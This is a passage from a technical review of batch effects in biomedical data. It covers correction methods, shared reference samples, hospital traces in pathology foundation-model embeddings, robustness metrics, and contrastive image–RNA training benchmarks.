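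To put numbers on their example, suppose a gene's true level, on a logarithmic scale, is 10 in group A and 14 in group B, and that the second batch adds 3 to every value. The simplest correction subtracts each batch's average from every value in that batch. A balanced design puts three samples from each group in each batch, while a confounded design puts all the A samples in the first batch and all the B samples in the second.

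| Design and correction | Average for A | Average for B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True levels | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Balanced, batch average subtracted | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Confounded, no correction | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Confounded, batch average subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confounded, shared reference subtracted | 1 | 5 | 4 |

In the confounded design, the correction removes the real difference of 4 along with the batch effect of 3, and the corrected data show no sign of the mistake. The last row assumes that both batches also included a reference sample with a true level of 9, which measured 9 in the first batch and 12 in the second.

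More elaborate methods can also remove real biological differences. If one batch contains only healthy people and the other only patients, mutual nearest neighbours will pair healthy T cells with diseased T cells and subtract the differences caused by disease. Harmony will shift the two groups together within each cluster. scVI can attribute the effects of disease to the batch label and leave them out of the embedding. A user can specify in ComBat which samples come from patients so that it preserves the difference, but when batch and disease coincide completely, its equations have no unique solution.

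### How well the corrections perform

Tests of correction software need one score for removing batch effects and another for preserving biological differences, because a program that replaced every cell's data with the same average would score perfectly on the first while erasing those differences.

Yu and colleagues tested seven correction methods on the Quartet samples, where the right answer is known. They selected data from different laboratories, instruments and dates to create a balanced and a confounded design. In one test, they sorted samples by family member and scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. ComBat and subtracting batch averages both scored 1 in the balanced design and about 0 in the confounded one.

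In another test, models trained on nine batches predicted the sex and age of the people sampled in six other batches. The models did equally well with and without correction when the data were balanced. With confounded data, ComBat, Harmony and subtracting batch averages were no better than leaving the data uncorrected, and sometimes worse.

Three methods performed better in both designs. Two of them, ratio-based scaling and RUVs, use a shared reference sample. The third, surrogate variable analysis, requires the user to specify which biological differences to keep. Yu and colleagues advise against using it to find unknown subtypes of a disease, because it may remove the differences that distinguish them.

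A high score for preserved biology can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues found that uncorrected data got their best clustering scores when each batch contained only one family member. The program was separating the batches, which looked like distinguishing people.

Software can work well when the overlap is only partial. Murchan and colleagues applied ComBat to features that pathology models had extracted from slides of colon cancer. They measured predictions by AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one of the models, a classifier's score for identifying each slide's hospital fell from 0.960 before correction to 0.506 after it, which is close to chance. The score for predicting microsatellite instability, a genetic trait that helps doctors choose treatments, hardly changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

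However, predictions of the patient's race and response to treatment got worse. Both varied between hospitals, so the classifiers may have been using the hospital as a shortcut, and removing that shortcut would be an improvement. ComBat may also have removed real differences in the tissue. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

Data still need correction when a foundation model is used. *Unified integration of spatial transcriptomics across platforms with LLOKI* describes a method for combining data from spatial platforms that measure different genes. The method, LLOKI, uses scGPT, a foundation model trained on single-cell RNA data. Before applying scGPT, it fills in missing values from similar cells until the data have about as many zeros as ordinary single-cell data. Afterwards, it aligns the batches.

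The developers' *Supplemental Information* (2025) gives adjusted Rand indices, which score how well the embeddings separate cell types before the batches are aligned. Some of these scores come from a version that fills in values without optimal transport, the matching method described in the theory section.

| Platform | scGPT alone | Missing values filled in first | Filled in without optimal transport |
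|---|---|---|---|
| MERSCOPE | 0.541 | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| MERFISH | 0.605 | 0.892 | 0.893 |
| STARmap | 0.197 | 0.423 | 0.351 |
| CosMx | 0.347 | 0.395 | 0.370 |
| Xenium | 0.451 | 0.522 | 0.542 |

Filling in values helped on all five platforms, and most of the benefit on MERFISH and Xenium did not depend on optimal transport. Part of the gain may be artificial, since filling in a cell's values from similar cells makes those cells more alike and easier to group. Large differences between platforms remained, although all the samples came from mouse brain. These scores measure only how well biology is preserved, not how well the last step removes batch effects.

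### Measuring against a shared reference

Ratio-based measurement is a compromise between uniform production and software correction. Each laboratory keeps its own instruments and protocol but measures a shared reference sample in every batch. It then reports each gene's level in a study sample divided by its level in the reference sample.

Suppose a tumour sample contains 400 molecules of a gene's RNA and the reference contains 200. A laboratory that detects 20% of the molecules counts 80 and 40, while one that detects 10% counts 40 and 20. Dividing the tumour count by the reference count gives 2 in both laboratories. On a logarithmic scale, this division becomes a subtraction, as in the last row of the table on correction.

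Zheng and colleagues applied the method to the Quartet samples, using one twin as the reference. Family members who could not be told apart in the pooled data before were now clearly separated. Using any of the other three as the reference gave similar results. In tests that combined several kinds of measurement, clustering scores stayed close to 1 whether the design was balanced or confounded.

Correction still helps when the reference is imperfect. Yu and colleagues added noise to the reference, with up to three times the normal standard deviation. The signal-to-noise score for RNA was still 4.7 in the balanced design and 10.3 in the confounded one, compared with slightly below 0 for uncorrected data.

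In another of the project's results, the correlation between RNA and protein levels among 224 genes rose from 0.39 to 0.8 when Zheng and colleagues used ratios. They had selected these genes because their RNA and protein levels rose and fell together in most batches, so 0.8 is not typical of all genes. The data also came from only the best RNA batch and the best protein batch, so the rise cannot come from removing differences between laboratories in either type of data.

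A more likely explanation is that ratios cancel anything that is constant for a gene. If cells rarely translate a certain mRNA, its protein will be scarce in both the sample and the reference, and dividing one by the other hides this. It also cancels differences in how easily an instrument detects each molecule. Ratios are good for comparing samples, but they discard information about which genes are most active within a sample. Recovering that information would require accurate absolute measurements of the reference.

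Reference samples add little to the cost of sequencing. Yu and colleagues recommend two or three in a batch of 96, and three would add 3.2%. That is much less than the 20% that Niepel and colleagues estimate for reproducible drug tests, although the two figures cover different kinds of work.

Ratios have several limits. They fail for genes that are inactive in the reference, so a reference made from B cells is of little use for genes active only in the liver. Laboratories have to include the reference from the start, which rules out most existing public data. The method also assumes that a batch affects the reference and the study samples equally. Yu and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation study in which ratios, like other methods, performed worse under strong confounding, but they suspect that the study made unrealistic assumptions about batch effects.

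The Quartet results may be too favourable, because the reference and study samples were the same type of cell from the same family. The people who tested the method also belong to the project that produces the reference materials. Neither Quartet paper trained a foundation model, so the benefit for such models is still uncertain.

The vials also cannot show how an hour's delay after surgery or a long soak in formalin affected a tumour, because they contain RNA and proteins that have already been extracted. The shared tissue that Aevermann and colleagues propose could go through more of the early steps of a real experiment. But no two pieces of tissue are identical, so some of the differences between laboratories would be biological.

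## Tests of trained models for traces of the laboratory

Batch effects in the training data do not always end up in the model, so researchers also test trained models for them. In one test, they train a simple classifier to predict which laboratory a sample came from, using the sample's embedding. If the classifier does much better than chance, the embedding carries a trace of the laboratory. In another, they find a sample's nearest neighbours, the samples with the most similar embeddings, and count how many share its biology and how many share its laboratory. Most results so far are for H&E images, in which differences in dye and scanner are easy to see.

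### Hospital signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The problem is older than foundation models. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to identify the hospital that had submitted each tumour slide. The slides covered more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer and came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour images and genetic data contributed by many hospitals. The networks' AUROC scores (0.5 is chance) were between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer.

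Colour normalisation, which adjusts images so that their colours match, did not stop networks from identifying the hospital a slide came from. The average score stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method, even when the method turned the images grey. Differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of this result, because a network given the patients' clinical details instead of their slides averaged only 0.623.

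Recognising a patient's hospital helps a network predict traits that vary between hospitals. In TCGA many traits do, including tumour stage in all six cancers. Howard and colleagues measured the effect by splitting patients into training and test sets in two ways. The usual split ignores hospitals, so the network is tested on new patients from hospitals it was trained on. The other puts all of a hospital's patients in the same set, so the test hospitals are always new. The table gives AUROC scores for some of the traits that networks predicted less well under the second split.

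| Trait | Cancer | Known hospitals | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion (two genes joined by mistake) | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Mucus-producing tumour | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The networks could predict 56 traits at known hospitals. At new hospitals, their scores fell for 51 of these traits, and they could no longer detect 20 of the 56. Colour normalisation reduced the share of predictable traits that became undetectable from 36% to between 18% and 27%, depending on the method.

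The networks' predictions hardly worsened for other traits, including the oestrogen receptor status of breast tumours, the grade of kidney tumours, and TP53 mutations in several cancers. For these traits, the networks had learned something about the tissue itself, even though they could have recognised the hospital. Some of the mutations that the networks could no longer detect were rare, so chance may explain part of the drop in performance.

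The ancestry result shows that the shortcut can cause errors about particular patients. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other slides from Chicago more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. The test included only three such patients, but one would expect this mistake from a network that recognises the hospital's slides.

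### The robustness index

Some pathology foundation models train on millions of slides, which might have solved this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten public models on 2,000 small patches of TCGA slides. The patches covered five cancers and five medical centres, with 100 for each of the 20 combinations of cancer and centre that TCGA could supply.

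For nearly every model, a linear classifier could identify the centre from the embeddings with at least 93% accuracy. It was usually less accurate at identifying the type of cancer. With Phikon-v2's embeddings, it identified the centre correctly for 99.3% of patches and the type of cancer for 83.0%.

High accuracy shows that the embedding contains the centre, but not how strongly the centre shapes it. De Jong and colleagues therefore introduced the robustness index, which compares two counts of neighbours:

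R = (neighbours with the same biology) ÷ (neighbours from the same centre)

They took the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, summed each count over all the patches, and then divided to get R. If R is above 1, biology shapes the embeddings more than the centre does.

As an invented example with ten neighbours instead of 50, take a patch of colon cancer from hospital A.

| | Colon cancer | Other cancers |
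|---|---|---|
| From hospital A | 3 | 4 |
| From other hospitals | 2 | 1 |

If five of a patch's neighbours share its cancer and seven share its hospital, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. On the real data, Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. The linear classifier could still identify the hospital from Virchow2's embeddings 95.7% of the time, so embeddings can clearly reveal the hospital even when they reflect biology more strongly.

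The three colon cancer neighbours from hospital A count on both sides of the division. They pull the index towards 1, although nobody can tell whether the cancer or the hospital made them similar. Kömen and colleagues left such neighbours out when they revised the index for PathoROB, a later benchmark. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the new formula as

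RI = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS is the number with different biology from the same centre. In the example, RI is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33. The new index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is equivalent to 1 on the old index. PathoROB also excludes neighbours from the same slide and sets the number of neighbours separately for each dataset.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that twenty models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB. The earlier test used different data, so its apparently worse result is not directly comparable. UNI2-h fell just short of the threshold in de Jong and colleagues' test but scored 0.757 on PathoROB, well above the new threshold. The index therefore describes a model on a particular set of tissues and hospitals and is not a fixed property of the model.

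The PathoROB results also give some evidence on whether more data of the usual kind makes models more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of data a model trained on and its robustness. The models also differ in design, so the data may not be the cause. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of the same slides scanned on different scanners, in which neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness.

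### A margin for each sample

An average over all samples can hide individual failures. The PathoROB index also leaves out any sample with no SO or OS neighbours close by. Grisi and colleagues found that this excluded more than half of the samples in Camelyon, a set of lymph node images with tumour and normal tissue. Which samples remained depended on the model, so models were compared on different samples.

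Their alternative gives every sample a score. It searches outward until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each kind, and then compares their average distances:

margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) ÷ (distance to OS + distance to SO)

If the average distance is 0.3 to the OS neighbours and 0.2 to the SO neighbours, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means the centre matters more than the biology for that sample. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models and DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows some of the Camelyon results.

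| Model | Accuracy for tumour or normal | Accuracy for the centre | Median margin | Samples with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 13% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 35% |

A classifier using Hibou-L's embeddings identifies tumours 97% of the time, even though the centre dominates the embeddings of nearly every sample. It can do this because the data include other tumour patches from the same centre for comparison. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the centre's influence.

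DINOv2-B had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was worse at recognising tumours. The comparison suggests that training on pathology slides can strengthen the trace of the centre as well as that of the biology.

Thirteen of the 20 pathology models had a positive median margin on Camelyon, and nearly all did on two other datasets. But every model had a negative average margin on the worst tenth of samples in all three datasets.

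### When the trace does harm

A trace of the hospital in a model's embeddings can be almost harmless. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. A linear classifier using Virchow2's embeddings identified which hospital a patch came from 99.98% of the time. A classifier trained to detect tumours had an AUROC of 0.9935 when its training slides came from both hospitals, and 0.9932 when it was trained at one hospital and tested at the other. Each hospital had supplied both tumours and normal tissue, so information about the hospital did not help the classifier find tumours.

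In the next experiment, the hospital perfectly predicted the label in the training set. All 3,200 normal patches in the new training set came from Radboud, and all 3,200 tumour patches came from Utrecht. In the test set, the normal patches came from Utrecht and the tumour patches from Radboud. With the same embeddings as before, the scores of the standard pathology models fell almost to zero, which means they ranked nearly every normal patch as more likely to be a tumour than the real tumours. Colour normalisation helped but did not solve the problem.

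Real datasets usually lie between these extremes. Grisi and colleagues gradually strengthened the link between the centre and the label in the training data and measured how much each model's performance fell. Models with higher median margins lost less, so the size of the trace matters once the centre and the label are linked. The rank correlation between margin and performance was 0.88 to 0.93 for test samples from known centres and 0.64 to 0.85 for samples from new ones.

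The trace can also cause errors in balanced data if the method relies on similarity. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by a vote of their nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours of the wrong cancer type. The analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied equal numbers of patches. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. A doctor who used such a model to search for similar cases could get slides with similar staining instead of similar tumours.

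A linear classifier should be less vulnerable because it can give less weight to the parts of an embedding that encode the centre. But De Jong and colleagues found that the patches neighbour voting got wrong because of the centre were also harder for a linear classifier.

If the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, a model can score equally well whether it has learned about the tumour or about the hospital, so doctors and researchers usually cannot tell from the score which it has learned. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting how the trait varies between hospitals and, where it does vary, testing only on hospitals that supplied no training data. This may also lead researchers to reject a real association if it exists at only one hospital.

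### Removing the trace from a finished model

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes SPECTRA, a method that trains an existing model to ignore differences in staining and scanning. It uses a public dataset called PLISM. To make the dataset, researchers cut neighbouring slices from one block containing 46 types of human tissue, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines. This gave 91 images of almost the same tissue.

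The developers trained on 50 of these combinations of stain and scanner and kept the other 41 for testing. At each training step, the program picks two of the 50 combinations and 900 places in the tissue. For each place, the model has to match the patch in one image to the correct one among the 900 in the other. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model can only tell them apart by the tissue. Training adjusts only added parameters, equal in number to less than 5% of those in the original model.

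The PathoROB index rose for all seven models tested. Phikon-v2 went from 0.470 to 0.836, and Virchow2 from 0.861 to 0.909. The embeddings distinguished biological classes almost exactly as well as before. The models also got better at matching patches across stains and scanners left out of training, although the tissue was the same.

The best versions appeared after 100 to 200 steps of 1,800 images each, which is very little compute compared with the models' original training. The researchers chose these versions by their PathoROB scores, so those scores are probably slightly too high. But the models also improved on benchmarks that the researchers did not use to choose the versions, including one on classifying tumours.

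This result weighs against the view that all training data must be uniform. The seven models kept everything they had learned from ordinary hospital slides, and brief further training on one carefully designed dataset removed much of the laboratory trace. But this required images of the same tissue under 50 combinations of stain and scanner, which more compute or more ordinary slides would not have provided.

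All the slices in PLISM came from the same block, so they shared the same delay before preservation and the same fixation. SPECTRA could not have learned to ignore differences in these steps. It still made embeddings more consistent between real hospitals, so staining and scanning probably account for much of the trace.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports similar gains. Its method raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks.

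Zhang and colleagues' system, GLMP, instead describes the tissue in words. It sorts the patches of a slide into ten groups and shows examples to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model from Google. It prompts Gemini to describe the cells and the structure of the tissue but leave out colour and brightness. Another model turns each description into an embedding, and each patch gets a weighted mix of the ten embeddings.

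A classifier could identify the hospital from these embeddings only 62% of the time on the Dutch slides, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers also asked about staining in the prompt, the hospital became much easier to identify, so the low figure depended on restricting the prompt to biology. GLMP lost no accuracy in the experiment where the hospital perfectly predicted the label.

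The description omits some useful information as well as the stain. On the Dutch slides, GLMP scored 0.971 when tested at a new hospital, below Virchow2's 0.993. On lung cancer slides from three institutions, it scored 0.891 at new institutions, slightly above the best pathology model's 0.881. These tests used only 56 and 30 slides, respectively. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash cut accuracy in detecting tumours from 91% to 74%, so better general-purpose models may reduce the problem without new tissue data.

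### Tumours stained at many hospitals

The best evidence that current models work despite differences between laboratories comes from a study of sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tumours that resemble them. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 14 diagnoses. The training slides all came from one London hospital, which had stained them by one protocol and scanned them on one type of machine. They then tested the classifiers on new slides from the same hospital and on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions.

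| Model | Accuracy on the hospital's own slides | Accuracy on slides from many institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The three best foundation models lost 6 to 10 percentage points when the slides came from a different laboratory. ResNet50, an older type of network that was not pretrained on pathology slides, lost over 35. Pretraining on such slides had therefore made the models much less sensitive to the change, even though their classifiers were trained on slides from only one laboratory.

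Adding 121 slides from other institutions to the 835 training slides closed much of the remaining gap for UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5. Virchow, TITAN and PRISM, another foundation model, showed no statistically significant improvement. Chai and colleagues did not test adding 121 more slides from the London hospital instead, so some of the benefit may have come from having more slides. The gains were large for two diagnoses that the classifiers had often missed, but three models did slightly worse on the London hospital's own slides. Training only on uniform slides therefore gave better results on that hospital's slides and worse results on those from other institutions, as the theory section's argument for variety predicts.

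The researchers sent slices of 14 tumours, each with a different diagnosis, to 30 hospital laboratories for staining, scanned the stained slides on three machines, and plotted each model's embeddings in two dimensions. Within each diagnosis, the embeddings from UNI-v2, which represents small patches, formed a separate group for each scanner. Those from TITAN, which represents whole slides, showed almost no grouping by scanner. Neither model's embeddings grouped by the laboratory that had stained the slides.

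This evidence is weaker than it looks because each diagnosis came from a single tumour, so the models could have been grouping slices of the same tumour instead of recognising the diagnosis. A two-dimensional map can also hide a trace of the laboratory that a classifier would find. Grisi and colleagues tested TITAN and three other whole-slide models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, and a classifier could identify the centre almost perfectly from each model's output. Only PRISM had a positive median margin.

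The two studies' results can both be right, because the sarcoma experiment varied only staining and scanning, while the prostate biopsies came from different patients and went through every step at different centres. Working with whole slides isn't enough to remove the trace either. In another of Chai and colleagues' experiments, PRISM did worse when the training and test slides came from different scanners, while TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate.

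### Cell images and RNA

In drug screens, a batch effect can hide the biology even when a model can't use it as a shortcut. In *Cell-DINO*, Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues (2025) trained a model on microscope images of cells and used its embeddings to predict how drugs work, testing it on more than 1,500 approved drugs in one line of lung cancer cells. The model scored 7.67 with sphering, the correction based on untreated wells, and 5.48 without it, a drop of 28%. Three other models' scores fell by between 19% and 36% without sphering.

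All four models had therefore learned technical differences that made it harder to see what the drugs did. Researchers could undo some of this damage by correcting the embeddings, without retraining the models. The experiment does not show how much the predictions would have improved with cleaner images. Moutakanni and colleagues warn that batch effects can also raise a score. This could happen if, for example, all the drugs with one mechanism were on the same plate.

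Models of RNA data have the same weakness. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested Geneformer and scGPT without further training on datasets that combined several batches. A good embedding would mix cells of the same type from different batches. Although Geneformer had been pretrained on tens of millions of cells from many laboratories, its embeddings often grouped cells by batch, and batch explained more of the variation in them than in the original gene counts. scGPT did better, but selecting the genes that vary most, without any neural network, often mixed the batches at least as well.

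## Measurements paired on the same tissue, and the models trained on them

The fourth part of the claim is that pairing modalities helps. In theory, paired measurements can reveal which properties occur together in a cell when separate measurements cannot, but this does not establish how much a working model gains. Researchers have trained several models on collections that pair each H&E image with a map of the RNA or proteins in the same piece of tissue.

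### How researchers make a paired dataset

A technician cuts the tissue block into sections, typically about 5 micrometres (µm) thick. The laboratory can then make all its measurements on one section or spread them over several. Measurements from one section are better matched, but each can damage the tissue for the next. *Histopathology-centered Computational Evolution of Spatial Omics* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main methods deal with this trade-off.

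| Method | What it measures | Resolution | H&E image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visium | RNA from nearly all genes | Spots 55 µm wide, each with several cells | Same section, stained first, high quality |
| Xenium, CosMx, MERSCOPE | RNA from a chosen panel of genes | Single cells | Same section, stained last, degraded |
| CODEX | 40 to 100 proteins | Single cells | Same section, stained last, degraded |
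| Orion | Up to 20 proteins | Single cells | Same section, stained last, high quality |
| CyCIF | Dozens of proteins | Single cells | Usually an adjacent section |

Hao and colleagues note that current software often treats all these H&E images alike. A model trained on the degraded ones may later have to work on cleaner hospital slides.

Using adjacent sections avoids the damage, but they don't contain all the same cells. Suppose cells are round and 10 µm across, about the size of many white blood cells. A cell touches a 5 µm section if its centre lies within a band 15 µm deep, and it also touches the next section if its centre lies within a particular 10 µm of that band. A third of the cells in one section are therefore missing from the next, and two-thirds are missing from the section after that. Cells that appear in two sections are cut at different heights, so their outlines differ.

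The next step is to align the images, usually in two stages. Rigid alignment rotates and shifts the whole image:

new position = R × old position + t

where R is the rotation and t the shift. Small errors in the rotation add up over distance. An error of a tenth of a degree moves a point 1 cm from the centre by 17 µm, which is more than the width of many cells. Elastic alignment then lets different regions move by different amounts, as if the image were on a rubber sheet, to correct for stretching and shrinkage. Cell nuclei make good landmarks, because they show up both in H&E and in DAPI, a fluorescent stain for DNA. On adjacent sections, many nuclei have no partner, and a flexible program may match them to the wrong neighbour.

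Finally, software outlines each cell, often by finding its nucleus and estimating how far the cell extends around it. The software then assigns each RNA molecule or protein signal to the cell whose outline contains it. Where cells are crowded or overlap, it assigns some molecules to the wrong cell.

Alignment errors matter more when the units being paired are smaller. If two maps are off by 5 µm, a square 55 µm wide still shares 91% of its area with its partner, but a square 10 µm wide shares only half. Most of the models below learn from patches of tissue that contain many cells, so they tolerate such errors fairly well but cannot learn much about which properties occur together in a single cell.

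Public datasets often need repairs before anyone can train on them. *HEST-1k* (Jaume, Doucet and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,229 human and mouse samples from 153 cohorts and 26 organs, each with both an H&E image and spatial transcriptomics. Most of the original datasets gave the alignment only for a low-resolution copy of the image, and some alignments were poor. For Visium samples, the researchers trained a program to find the reference markers at the corners of the capture area. For Xenium samples, they aligned the DAPI image to the H&E image. They also recalculated the scale of each image from known distances. For example, the centres of neighbouring Visium spots are 100 µm apart, so if they are 200 pixels apart in the image, each pixel is 0.5 µm wide.

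Jaume and colleagues produced 2.1 million pairs of image patches and RNA profiles without making any new laboratory measurements. The data are harmonised but not standardised, because the tissue went through many protocols. They therefore supply the batch-correction methods ComBat, Harmony and mutual nearest neighbours with the data.

### How a model learns to match an image with its RNA

Many models trained on such pairs use contrastive learning. One network, the image encoder, turns an H&E patch into an embedding, and another, the gene encoder, does the same for an RNA profile. Training adjusts the networks so that the embeddings from a true pair are similar and those from mismatched pairs are not. For each image in a small batch of pairs, the loss is

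loss for image i = −log[exp(τ × s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(τ × s(i, j))]

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and RNA profile j, the sum covers all the profiles in the batch, and τ is a learned scaling factor. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct profile. In a batch of three pairs, the scaled similarities might be 2 for the correct profile and 1 and 0 for the others. The probability is then 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. A model that could not tell the profiles apart would give each a probability of 1/3 and have a loss of 1.10. The program also calculates the loss in the other direction, from RNA to images, and averages the two.

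After training, the image encoder can run on its own, so a hospital would need only an ordinary H&E slide. The slide's embedding should reflect whatever the encoder learned about RNA.

Differences in how the laboratory processed each tissue section can also help a model match images to RNA. If a batch contains patches from 50 sections, a model that can recognise the section from the image alone and from the RNA alone can rule out most of the wrong matches without learning how tissue structure relates to gene activity.

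### HESCAPE

*A Large-Scale Benchmark of Cross-Modal Learning for Histology and Gene Expression* (Gindra, Palla and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on HESCAPE, a benchmark of about 620,000 pairs from 54 donors, all measured with Xenium. Each pair is an H&E patch and the summed RNA counts from a square 55 µm wide. The data cover six gene panels, and the researchers trained on each one separately.

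They combined five image encoders, all pretrained on pathology slides, with four gene encoders. One gene encoder was a small network trained from scratch. Another, DRVI, extends scVI and was trained on the panel's RNA data. The other two, scFoundation and Nicheformer, were foundation models pretrained on tens of millions of cells.

The first test was to find the RNA profile for a given image, or the image for a given profile. The table shows how often the correct match was among the model's top five, averaged over both directions, for the image encoder Gigapath combined with DRVI. No donor had samples in both the training and test sets.

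| Panel | Tissue | Donors | Patches | Correct match in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5K | Seven organs | 7 | 178,817 | 34% |
| Immuno-oncology | Five organs | 5 | 67,050 | 34% |
| Multi-tissue | Eight organs | 15 | 132,040 | 37% |
| Colon | Bowel | 3 | 61,067 | 39% |
| Breast | Breast cancer | 5 | 127,960 | 45% |
| Lung | Lung | 19 | 56,689 | 68% |

The lung panel had the fewest patches and by far the best result. All its samples came from one study of pulmonary fibrosis, while the other panels mostly pooled samples from several sources. This fits the idea that producing data uniformly helps. But the lung panel also had the most donors and covered only one organ and one main disease, and any of these could explain the result.

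Gindra and colleagues blame batch effects for the weaker results. They scored how well RNA profiles from the training, validation and test sets mixed within groups of similar profiles, and found that matching worked better on panels where the profiles mixed well. But this score falls whenever the test patients differ from the training patients, whether the cause is technical or biological, and the researchers note that tumours vary more from patient to patient than fibrotic lungs do. The pattern also rests on only six panels.

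DRVI, a small model trained on closely matching data, was usually the best gene encoder. With Gigapath on the lung panel, it found the correct image for 71% of RNA profiles, compared with 55% for Nicheformer, 54% for scFoundation and 49% for the network trained from scratch. Nicheformer and scFoundation had each been trained on tens of millions of other cells.

The image encoder could matter even more. Replacing Gigapath with CTransPath on the same panel cut the success rate from 71% to 16%. Gigapath had trained on about 1.1 billion unpaired patches and CTransPath on 15 million. Scale doesn't fully explain the gap, because CONCH reached 60% after training on only about a million images with captions. Still, what an encoder had learned from unpaired images greatly affected how well it could use the paired data.

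Compute also limited the study. scFoundation ran out of memory on the two largest panels. In a side experiment on the 5K panel, training both encoders instead of only the image encoder raised the success rate for matching an image to its RNA from 29% to 36%. The researchers lacked the compute to do this throughout the study, but they also left the gene encoders unchanged to keep them from absorbing batch effects.

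### Does matching RNA improve the image encoder?

Finding matches mainly checks that training worked. Doctors and drug developers would care more about whether the image encoder gets better at other tasks. Gindra and colleagues tested this by predicting nine mutations and other tumour traits from TCGA slides, keeping each hospital's slides together in either the training or the test set. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right (1 is perfect). The aligned encoders had trained on the multi-tissue panel.

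| Trait | Gigapath | Gigapath, aligned | UNI | UNI, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal: microsatellite instability | 0.484 | 0.558 | 0.472 | 0.465 |
| Colorectal: BRAF | 0.381 | 0.394 | 0.325 | 0.395 |
| Colorectal: KRAS | 0.491 | 0.474 | 0.495 | 0.364 |
| Breast: oestrogen receptor | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast: progesterone receptor | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.817 |
| Breast: HER2 | 0.388 | 0.401 | 0.439 | 0.368 |
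| Lung: EGFR | 0.149 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.329 |
| Lung: KRAS | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Lung: TP53 | 0.705 | 0.668 | 0.693 | 0.649 |

Contrastive training improved Gigapath's predictions on seven of the nine traits but UNI's on only three. On average, Gigapath's score rose by 0.025 and UNI's fell by 0.018. These results do not support the abstract's claim that contrastive training "consistently improves" the prediction of mutations. The largest gain, for EGFR, only brought a very poor score closer to what UNI had achieved without any RNA data.

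The gain of 0.074 for microsatellite instability is also uncertain, because the aligned model's scores varied between test rounds with a standard deviation of 0.091. When the researchers aligned Gigapath on the 5K panel instead, its score was 0.473, slightly below the original. The results may be mixed partly because some panels did not measure the relevant genes. The aligned encoders could learn about TP53, for example, only through other genes that vary with it.

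In the next test, the models had to predict gene activity from an image. Training on RNA made the predictions worse, although one would expect it to help most on this task. After alignment on the multi-tissue panel, the correlation between predicted and measured activity fell for all three image encoders on all four panels tested. For Gigapath, it fell from 0.338 to 0.277 on the 5K panel and from 0.609 to 0.549 on the lung panel. However, squared errors on the breast panel fell by about 30%, so the aligned encoders may have been better at predicting a gene's overall level there but worse at predicting where it was high or low.

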